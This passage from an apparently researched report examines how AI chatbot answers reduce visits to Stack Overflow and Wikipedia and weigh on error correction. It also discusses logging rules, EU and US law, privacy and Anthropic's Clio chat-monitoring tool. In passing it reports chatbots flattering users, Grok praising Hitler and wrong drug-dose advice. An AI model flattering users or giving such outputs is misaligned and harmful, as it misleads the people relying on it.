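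After Grok's off-topic replies, xAI published the chatbot's hidden instructions on GitHub, a site that keeps a history of changes. Outsiders can see how the instructions change, much as they can with a Wikipedia page, but the model itself stays private. Publishing the instructions didn't prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI said the faulty update behind those replies had been active for 16 hours.

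## Whether AI answers draw people away from public sites

AI systems learn from public sites that volunteers write and correct, and often look things up there. But their private answers may weaken those sites. A programmer with an error message might once have posted it on Stack Overflow, where others could answer her, correct each other and leave the result for the next person. If she asks a chatbot instead, the site loses a visit, a question and perhaps a future contributor. With fewer contributors, more of its old answers go uncorrected, and later AI systems have worse pages to draw on.

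The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has the same worry. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes its warning that "with fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". Researchers have good evidence that AI answers reduce visits and questions, but much less evidence about what happens afterward.

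### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weekly questions and answers combined had fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000, a drop of roughly 7,000 a year. They fell by 20,000 more in the next six months, nearly six times as fast as before.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's share of this decline using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the event hardly touched. The comparison group consisted of the Russian version of Stack Overflow, a Chinese site for programmers and two mathematics sites. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and at the time it was bad at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts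 on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect may be larger. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates a similar fall in questions alone, of 14% on average and 28% by May 2023.

The earlier decline can't easily explain these results, because the five sites had moved roughly together during 2022. Stack Overflow's strict moderation, which users had complained about for years, might explain a slow decline but not a sudden drop. The site also banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release, which could complicate the comparison, but the ban mainly removed posts that nobody would have written without ChatGPT.

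Some of the missing questions were no loss, because somebody had already answered them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3% of posts are duplicates, far too few to account for a 25% fall. But a question can be redundant without being an exact duplicate, so the estimate probably understates how many questions the site could lose without harm.

Researchers disagree about what kind of post disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in quality, as measured by other users' votes. Posts by people who had posted up to 100 times before fell by about 22%, compared with 8% for first-time posters. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* instead reports that the remaining questions were better, and that the site attracted and kept fewer new users. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024)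 also reports a sharp fall among newcomers. This disagreement matters because future experts have to start as newcomers. Burtch and his co-authors found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, and suggest that social ties kept people there.

Later data support the view that easy questions declined first. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and 15% advanced. Three years after its release, about 7% were basic and 54% advanced.

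These are shares of a shrinking total. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow halved between May 2022 and May 2024. If the number of Python questions also halved, basic ones fell by 90% and advanced ones rose by about 80%. If Python questions fell by more than 72%, advanced ones fell too. The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that Stack Overflow already covered heavily, so people who still search the site can often find an old answer.

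Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted users by whether they had mainly asked or mainly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT. In the following year, those who had mainly answered posted fewer answers. Those who had mainly asked began to answer more, in text that was more like ChatGPT's, and the people they answered accepted a smaller share of their answers. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for mostly asking questions one year will tend to have a more ordinary mix the next. The study had no comparison site to show how large that effect was.

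### Visits to Wikipedia

The best evidence on Wikipedia concerns Google's AI Overviews, which launched in the United States in May 2024 but didn't become standard in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

The average English Wikipedia article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines in the five months before AI Overviews launched and 3,559 in the eight months after, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%, which serves as an estimate of how much the English ones would have fallen without AI Overviews. English articles therefore kept 84.3% of their visits and German articles 89.2%. The ratio of the two is 94.5%, so the estimated effect of AI Overviews is a loss of about 5.5%. A separate comparison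 with French articles gives a loss of 4.8%. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss had come from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. The actual drop was probably smaller, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024.

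The result depends on the German and French editions being good stand-ins. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the effect would become statistically uncertain if the trends had drifted apart for other reasons by about 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, or 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure.

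AI summaries can also send people to a public site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. These summaries often cite Reddit, which rarely ranks at the top of ordinary search results.

ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia is less clear. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) compared six languages in which ChatGPT was available with six spoken mainly in countries where it wasn't. Up to January 2024, views rose for most languages in both groups, but the increase was generally smaller where ChatGPT was available. The researchers found no consistent change in edits.

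An average over a whole language edition could hide losses on particular articles. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, therefore asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia articles on the subjects of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia pages, then compared pages that resembled the model's version with pages that didn't. In their first six months, the similar pages got about 29,000 fewer views a month than the comparison predicted, and perhaps seven fewer edits, though the difference in edits could easily be due to chance.

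However, the gap opened because views of the dissimilar pages rose, while views of the similar pages barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the dissimilar pages were probably more often about recent news, which attracts readers for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Lyu and colleagues adjusted for the month each page was created, but that may not remove the problem.

### Human readers and bots

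Wikipedia's traffic figures were misleading for a while because they counted some bots as people. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the Wikimedia Foundation traced a spike in visits from Brazil in May 2025 to bots designed to look human. Human traffic had seemed to be holding up, but after the Foundation improved its detection, human page views turned out to be about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Bots the Foundation could identify made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Undetected bots may also have inflated the rise in views that Reeves, Yin and Simperl found.

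In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline in page views and in visits from Google "a structural shift" rather than a temporary one. It aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

The Foundation blames social media as well as AI. In an essay for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board cites outside estimates that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. He doubts that AI summaries explain the drop and sees a generational change in how people look for information. The estimated loss from AI Overviews is only about 5%, so other causes could explain most of the drop, although that estimate covers only the first eight months of AI Overviews.

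### Fewer editors, but since 2007

Edits to English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, long before chatbots. The number of people editing articles each month has since fallen by 69%, according to calculations in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026). The busiest 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work, so the site would suffer more if a few of them left.

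Immediately after ChatGPT's release, edits to Wikipedia's policy pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. Edits to articles' discussion pages, where people often point out mistakes, rose by about 11%, though the evidence for that rise is weak. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the trend for either type of page up to July 2025. But they used article edits as the baseline, so they would have missed any effect that reduced edits to articles and to these other pages equally.

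Readers can leave within weeks, while editors may take years to lose interest. Earlier research suggests that people contribute more when they have a bigger audience, so the lack of a visible fall in editing by 2025 is only mildly reassuring.

### Lost visits and lost corrections

None of these studies measured whether errors now last longer or whether articles have become less accurate, and nobody seems to have published such a measurement. The closest substitute is votes on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no detectable change in the number of votes a post received in its first five weeks, so the average post apparently got as much attention as before.

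A 5% loss of readers should slow repairs only slightly. If one view in 1,000 leads to a report, a page that used to get 200 views a day would get its first report after 5.3 days on average instead of five. Wikipedia's patrollers, who work from the list of recent changes, don't depend on page views. The slowdown would be larger if the readers who left were the ones most likely to notice errors.

AI answers that repeat the page are a bigger problem. Suppose that for every person who reads the error on the page, another gets it from an AI summary and never opens the source. Then the error misleads 2,000 people before anyone reports it, instead of 1,000, even if the page has lost no visitors.

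Researchers could use Wikipedia's page histories to test whether errors are being fixed more slowly. For example, they could measure how quickly editors fix citations to retracted papers, and compare articles that lost many readers to AI answers with articles that lost few.

Such a study of Stack Overflow would have to account for how poorly correction worked there before ChatGPT. Users can comment on an answer to point out a mistake, but *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites a finding that only 4.6% of answers are edited after any comment. One answer used a method that had been obsolete for more than a decade before a comment prompted an update. The 4.6% figure understates how well correction worked, because *RAG-Reflect* (2026) notes that most comments don't call for an edit. But many requests for updates also go unanswered for years, and people who read only the answer miss the warnings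 in the comments.

### AI tools for editors

Both papers propose AI tools that would use the comments to update the answers. Other tools could help Wikipedia's editors, for instance by finding contradictions, which affect at least 3.3% of its facts. Reeves, Yin and Simperl describe an experiment in which Wikipedia users saw alternative citations for poorly supported claims and were twice as likely to prefer the one an algorithm had found.

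An editor of Korean Wikipedia built WikiVault, which uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 55 people used it in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content. Other editors couldn't review it all fast enough, so they organized extra reviews and eventually limited the tool's use.

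The tool marks every edit made with it, so anyone can list those edits and check them. An error in a WikiVault translation therefore ends up in a shared text, where the next reader can fix it.

English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block AI-written content, with few exceptions. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares the flood of poor AI contributions that open projects receive to an attack that overwhelms a website with requests. If that is right, AI may harm correction more by using up reviewers' time than by drawing readers away. The Korean case suggests that the harm depends partly on who uses the tools, since most WikiVault users were experienced editors, and even they produced more than others could check.

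### Poorer sources for later AI answers

The last step in the chain is the least certain. AI developers have relied heavily on Stack Overflow for training data, and in 2024 OpenAI made a deal to use its content directly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that models trained on other models' output lose quality, like photocopies of photocopies. They also note that the provider can still learn from private chats. But other developers and the public can't, much as nobody else learns from a programmer in the knowledge-collapse model who fixes her own problem and posts nothing.

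Nobody has shown that declining use of public sites has made AI answers worse. Models have become far better at programming while Stack Overflow has shrunk. One likely reason is that developers can train models on code that a computer runs and tests, so they need fewer human explanations. A computer can't check facts about drug doses or election rules that way. A chatbot that looks up a neglected page can also repeat the page's errors immediately, without retraining.

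The chain may partly correct itself, because poor AI answers on a subject give people a reason to ask in public again, and their questions produce new material. Han and colleagues found that subjects with few posts before ChatGPT gained a larger share of questions afterwards. The share of questions about OpenAI's own programming interface rose almost nineteenfold. But people return to public sites only if they notice that the AI answer was poor.

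## Requiring logs of AI answers

Other people can check a private answer later if somebody keeps a copy. Christakis (2026), a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbot providers already store conversations for between a few days and several years, depending on the company and the user's settings. A logging rule would specify what providers must keep, for how long, and who else may read it.

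### What a useful log holds

When a patient complains that a chatbot told him to take methotrexate daily, an engineer who wants to know why needs a record of:

- the answer, exactly as the patient saw it
- his question and earlier messages, which may show that he brought up "daily" himself
- the web passages the system retrieved, because the pages may have changed since
- the model version, hidden instructions and settings such as temperature
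- any stored memories the system used
- the date and time

With this record, she can ask the same system the same question 100 times. If "daily" appears about four times, the error is systematic. If it never appears, it was either a one-off or too rare to show up in 100 tries. She can also remove the retrieved passages and ask again to see whether a web page caused the error.

A full log can contain more than the user saw. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that chatbots often look up facts about the user in the background and add them to the prompt, and that developers probably store these steps in some form. The stored steps may explain a strange answer, but they also include information the user didn't type that day.

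### Who would read it

| Reader | What they can do | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Show the exact answer to an expert | Errors they have no reason to suspect |
| A professional using the system at work | Recognize errors in their own field | Errors that only other workplaces get |
| The provider | Compare all users' answers and repair the system | Errors that its staff can't recognize |
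| A regulator | Demand records and order repairs | Faults that nobody has complained about |
| Vetted researchers | Compare answers independently and publish | Anything the company doesn't keep or hand over |
| A court | Establish what one person was told | Errors outside the dispute |

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that a New Mexico judge has already demanded chatbot records from Meta in a lawsuit over children's mental health.

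Keeping a log doesn't correct errors unless someone reads it. The invented judgment *R v J* was in the Crown Prosecution Service's file for months before the boy's lawyers looked it up. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organizational chart as proof that somebody oversees their AI system. It argues that they need a named reviewer with the authority to act, a trigger for stepping in, and a way to escalate problems.

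Providers already use automated programs to flag alarming conversations, and staff then decide whether to call the police, as Christakis describes in the second part of his study (2026). A provider could look for wrong drug doses in a similar way, but its program would need a reliable medical source to compare them with. Outsiders would also want to know how often the program was right, and Christakis says the error rates of existing programs are almost entirely hidden from the public.

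### Reading a random sample

The formula for readers of a shared page also applies to reviewers who sample logs. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n random logs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. Reviewers have to read about 30,000 logs to reduce that chance to 5%. At two minutes per log, this takes 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person.

They also have to recognize the fault when they see it. If they would recognize it only half the time, they need 60,000 logs.

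A random sample of logs can miss a rare fault that still does a lot of harm. If reviewers find no example of a fault in 30,000 logs, they can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one answer in 10,000. On a service that gives 100 million answers a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 wrong answers a day. Random samples are much better at finding common faults, since a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear about 30 times in 30,000 logs.

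Targeted review takes far less reading. If one in 400 questions to a hospital chatbot is about methotrexate, and the chatbot wrongly answers 4% of those with "daily", the error affects one answer in 10,000. A pharmacist who reads only the methotrexate logs would need to read 74 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error, which would take about two and a half hours.

But she has to know that methotrexate is worth checking. This is realistic for medicines, because hospitals already keep lists of drugs for which mistakes are especially dangerous. Drawing up such a list for local tenancy rules would be much harder.

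Users' objections could help reviewers find errors that nobody had thought to list. If users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, errors are four times as common among disputed answers as among all answers. Reviewers would then need about 7,500 disputed logs instead of 30,000 random ones. But reviewers who read only disputed answers would miss errors that users like, such as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, so they would still need some random logs.

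### Letting an AI system sort the chats

Anthropic's tool Clio analyzes large numbers of chats without people having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
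3. The program discards groups with too few conversations or user accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 made-up chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 chats cost $48.81. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Someone reading one conversation at a time can miss this kind of coordinated misuse.

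These results show that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but not that it can notice wrong answers. It might well put 10,000 chats about methotrexate into one group called "Explain arthritis medication", even if 400 people were told to take it daily and 9,600 were told weekly. A provider could change the first step so that the model records the schedule given in each answer. Clio would then probably separate the two schedules, and an analyst could see that they conflict. But if every answer gave the same wrong schedule, the analyst would see no conflict.

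Clio's privacy protections also hide rare errors. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of Clio discarding any group of fewer than 50 chats. An error that reached 30 patients could therefore disappear from the results. The published Clio analysis also left out Anthropic's business customers, so it wouldn't have covered a hospital's own chatbot built on Claude.

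Search data raises the same difficulty. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google lost a dispute over the search records it has to share with competitors in the European Union. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of the unique queries. An unusual query may identify the person who typed it, but removing it may also remove the only query about a particular combination of drugs.

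Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't mathematically guarantee privacy. In their test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the analysts, but a test like that doesn't show what a determined attacker could extract. In 2025, researchers at Google described a tool called Urania that does come with a mathematical guarantee, known as differential privacy. This guarantee strictly limits how much any one conversation can change the published result, so an error that appears in only a few conversations will hardly show.

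### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most of these systems, the article doesn't say that logs must include the question or the answer. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

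Providers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system in their work. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change either period. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline".

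Article 26 also addresses the problem of unread logs, at least in principle. Deployers must monitor how the system works, assign competent people to oversee it, and immediately report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. Even after those dates, a grace period can exempt systems that were already on the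 market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. In practice, the Act will require logs mostly when institutions use AI to make decisions about people. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants, for example, will have to keep them. People who use AI to make their own decisions are normally outside the rules, such as a patient who asks ChatGPT about methotrexate at home, a tenant who asks about an eviction appeal, or a voter who asks about a ballot deadline. They are using a general-purpose chatbot, and the Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal reasons.

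The Digital Omnibus also gave new powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as systems that are part of a very large search engine. During an inspection, its officials may examine and copy a company's data and records, but this power doesn't oblige the company to keep records of ordinary chats.

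### Researchers' access to ChatGPT

Researchers in Europe may get access through a different law, the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

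*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, such as risks to elections or public health. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service, which is useful for studying posts on a social network but of little use for studying private answers.

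It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) concludes that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine agree that the rules now apply to the search function, but think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system". If Stan's narrower reading is right, researchers could ask for data on ChatGPT's answers about voting deadlines only if those answers used search.

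*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, who describes this kind of access as helpful but not a perfect solution. One reason is that researchers can request only data that a company still has.

### The United States

American chatbot laws have mostly dealt with what chatbots tell people, especially people in crisis. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes New York's law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Operators must have procedures to detect signs that a user may be suicidal and refer that user to crisis services, and they must regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California has a similar law with a broader definition of a companion chatbot. Starting in July 2027, it will require operators to report each year how often they referred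 users to crisis services. The reports will contain no personal information, so they are one way to collect figures from private chats, but they won't measure how often chatbots were wrong.

Neither law requires providers to log answers so that others can find factual errors. Congress has also considered chatbot bills, but Zweifel-Keegan finds that these and the state bills focus on safety and rarely address privacy. The Consumer Federation of America has published a model bill that raises the question of users' right to see their own chat logs, among other issues.

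Logging can even get a company sued. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes lawsuits that accuse companies of illegally recording conversations with their website chatbots. People filed more of these suits in 2025 than in the previous four years combined, and the defendants included healthcare companies and insurers. A company that follows every rule about what its chatbot must tell users could still be sued for recording them without proper consent.

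### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would never type into a search engine. In Christakis's example, someone who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" reveals a worry. With a chatbot, the same person might explain that he has been ill for three weeks, is terrified, hasn't told his wife, and can't afford a specialist until next month. Christakis concludes that a leaked or reviewed chatbot conversation exposes much more of a person's life than a search does.

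The surveys he cites suggest that many users don't expect anyone to keep this information. In one, 45% of American adults said companies operating chatbots should never store health information. In another, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with a chatbot. In a British study, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

Privacy also affects how good the answers are. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that people will be afraid to ask about abortion pills or how to leave an abusive partner if others may read their questions. Patients may also leave out details that the chatbot needs. Suppose a logging rule lets a provider find the methotrexate fault and protect 400 of the next 10,000 patients who ask. If the same rule makes 5% of those 10,000 hide a kidney disease or a drinking problem, 500 people get advice based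 on incomplete information. Most of them might come to no harm, and the 5% is only a guess, but logging could make some answers worse while it helps to correct others.

Reporting an error can reduce a user's privacy. Christakis found that clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT or Grok can let the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. A patient who knows this has a reason not to report an answer that gives the wrong dose.

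### What courts and search engines exposed

In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. *The New York Times* and others had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. *The Surveillance State*, a commentary on the order by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, advises lawyers to assume that everything they type into ChatGPT is permanent. justnice's *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* notes that the order didn't cover business and education customers or those with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing, so it mainly affected ordinary users. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025.

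In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations to the opposing lawyers. A demand for another 108 million, with identifying details removed, followed within three months. Christakis's second paper points out that almost all of these chats belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Opposing lawyers can also use people's own chats against them in court. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) describes a young man who had sued social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public court record.

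According to Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026), a defendant in a criminal case asked a chatbot to write reports on his defense strategy, and a judge refused to treat about 31 of the resulting documents as confidential lawyer–client communications. Reuters' *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers* (2026) reports that after the ruling, some American lawyers warned clients not to confide in chatbots. The law is still unsettled. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* disagrees with the argument that, because a chatbot isn't a person, people don't give up confidentiality by telling it something.

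The police face stricter rules than people in civil lawsuits. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that both prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the US Stored Communications Act, and EFF argues that the government needs a warrant to read them. But a warrant requirement wouldn't have helped the young man whose opponents in a civil lawsuit obtained his chats.

Some chats became public without a court order. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had created links to these conversations and ticked a box that made them discoverable, but some probably didn't realize that strangers would find them. OpenAI soon removed the option.

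These cases are a strong argument against giving more people access to logs, but a weaker one against logging rules in general, because the companies had stored the chats without any such rule. In *Digital Dirty Laundry*, Cotton (2026) argues that what people reveal to chatbots could be valuable evidence about human behavior, but that the companies controlling the logs get most of the benefit and independent researchers are largely shut out. Without a logging rule, providers would still have the chats and be almost the only ones able to check them for errors.

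How much a logging rule reduces privacy depends on what it adds to existing practice. If a company already keeps chats for 30 days, letting a regulator inspect a sample of them adds one reader. Requiring the company to keep every chat for six months means that it holds about six times as many at any moment, all of which a court could demand or a thief could steal.

### Ways to keep logs more safely

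Deleting logs quickly limits how much can leak, but some errors are discovered only after the logs are gone. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada his screenshot about three months after the chatbot's answer, and the false citation in the prosecution file lasted 169 days. Logs kept for 30 days would have been gone in both cases, but logs kept for six months would just have covered them. A provider could delete most chats after 30 days and keep only those that a user or a program had flagged. That would preserve evidence for known complaints, but the provider couldn't later search the deleted chats for other people who got the same wrong answer. A court can also override the deletion schedule, as one did with OpenAI's.

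Users could keep the logs themselves. The provider would give each user a copy with a digital signature, a code that lets anyone check whether someone has altered the text. This would have settled the arguments over fake screenshots of Google's AI Overviews in 2024. It would also have helped Moffatt, and nobody else would have had to read his chat. But reviewers would see only the logs users chose to send them, so they would miss many of the errors nobody suspects. And if a user is later involved in a lawsuit, the other side may still demand their copy.

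Redaction (removing names and other identifying details) works well for a short question about a common drug. It is much harder for a long personal story, where a rare illness, a small town and a job may together identify someone. Also removing medical details can make it impossible to judge whether a dose was right for that patient.

Another option is to seal the logs and open them only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash. This exposes very few people's chats, and it suits cases like that of the woman with epilepsy whose parents are suing OpenAI, where the question is exactly what ChatGPT told her. But the logs may stay sealed when they are needed, because a doctor who treats a patient for methotrexate poisoning, for example, may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Sealed logs also can't reveal a fault before it has hurt somebody.

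Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health, with no training on them, no advertising, strict limits on storage and as little human review as possible. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI, because they are processed in hardware that it can't see into. A company that can't read chats can't hand them over, but it also can't check them for errors. This conflict between privacy and error checking is greatest for health questions, where people most need privacy and a wrong answer can do the most harm.

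Privacy and error correction may be partly compatible. A provider could run a checking program inside the sealed hardware and release only a total, such as how many answers about methotrexate wrongly recommended a daily dose. That would be enough to reveal the fault and test whether a repair had worked. If the hardware kept patients' chats, it could also show a correction to those who had received the wrong answer, without identifying them to the company. Users would have to trust that the program counted only wrong doses, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect its code.

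## Requiring shared or citable answers

A log lets a few authorized people read an answer afterward. A stricter rule could let anyone read the answer or the material behind it. Providers could give the same approved answer to everyone who asks a given question, give each answer its own permanent link, or link every claim in an answer to a public source.

| Design | What it restores | What stays broken |
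|---|---|---|
| One approved answer | Many people read and report on the same words, and later askers get the repaired text | Only the body that approves the text can repair it |
| Permanent link | The user can show other people the exact words | Nobody else comes across the answer, and later askers get a different one |
| Source-linked claims | The user can check each claim, and the source's own readers can correct the source | Only the user can notice that the answer misstates its source |

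An approved answer is a shared text like an encyclopedia article, so the first report of an error can protect everyone who asks later. The hard part is deciding which questions count as the same. Google removed its liver-test summaries, for example, but not for slightly reworded searches. A system that matched questions by meaning would cover more wordings, but it would sometimes give a person the approved answer to a different question.

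A permanent link lets a user who already suspects an error show a pharmacist or a court exactly what the chatbot wrote, as Jake Moffatt did with his screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot. It doesn't bring in any readers by itself. The text at the link must stay unchanged, mistakes included, to be useful as evidence, but the provider can add a correction notice above it.

When a chatbot links to its sources, part of the work of correcting errors falls to the people who maintain those sources. But if an encyclopedia has "weekly" and the chatbot writes "daily", the encyclopedia's editors never find out.

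### A question about two drugs

Suppose a woman takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis. A doctor who doesn't know this prescribes co-trimoxazole for an infection, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take both. Normally she shouldn't, because together they can cause a fatal shortage of blood cells. Co-trimoxazole contains the antibiotic trimethoprim, which, like methotrexate, interferes with folate, a vitamin that bone marrow needs to make blood cells.

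The provider could build the answer from a public part and a private part. The public part is an entry on methotrexate and trimethoprim at a permanent address. It describes the danger, lists the medical sources, and has a version number, a date and a history of corrections. The history might show that version 3 left out co-trimoxazole until a pharmacist complained. Anybody can challenge the entry, including pharmacists who never use the chatbot. The private part covers what depends on the patient, such as her kidney function, her other drugs, and what to do if she has already taken two tablets. Because the entry contains nothing about her, publishing it doesn't expose her chat.

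The system still has to apply the entry to her case. If she types "Bactrim", a brand name for co-trimoxazole, and the system doesn't connect it with trimethoprim, it may miss the entry and tell her the combination is safe. The entry is correct, so the people who read it have nothing to report.

Suppose 10,000 patients ask about this combination. Without a shared entry, the chatbot gets the rule wrong for 300 of them and misapplies a correct rule for another 200. If a well-corrected entry prevents 90% of the errors about the rule, the total falls from 500 to 230, and 200 of those are in the private part, where only the patient can see them.

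The provider could reduce these errors by listing the facts each answer relies on, such as "You take methotrexate weekly, and your new antibiotic contains trimethoprim." Patients can check a list of their medicines against the packets more easily than they can judge a rule about drug interactions. If the system missed the trimethoprim, though, the list would omit it too, and the patient might not notice.

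Pharmacists could also write questions and correct answers for invented patients, such as one asking about Bactrim, and the provider could publish how well the chatbot does on them. These questions would work like the tests programmers add after fixing a bug. The published results would show the public many of the chatbot's mistakes in applying the rules without revealing any real patient's chat.

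### Public answers with few readers

Grok's replies on X already have public addresses. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of them from the spring of 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If one reader in a thousand reports an error, a wrong reply with 44 readers has about a 4% chance of being reported. Making answers public therefore does little to correct one-off errors. It helps more with systematic errors, because 10,000 replies with the same mistake would have about 440,000 views at 44 views each, although readers might not realize that the mistake was widespread.

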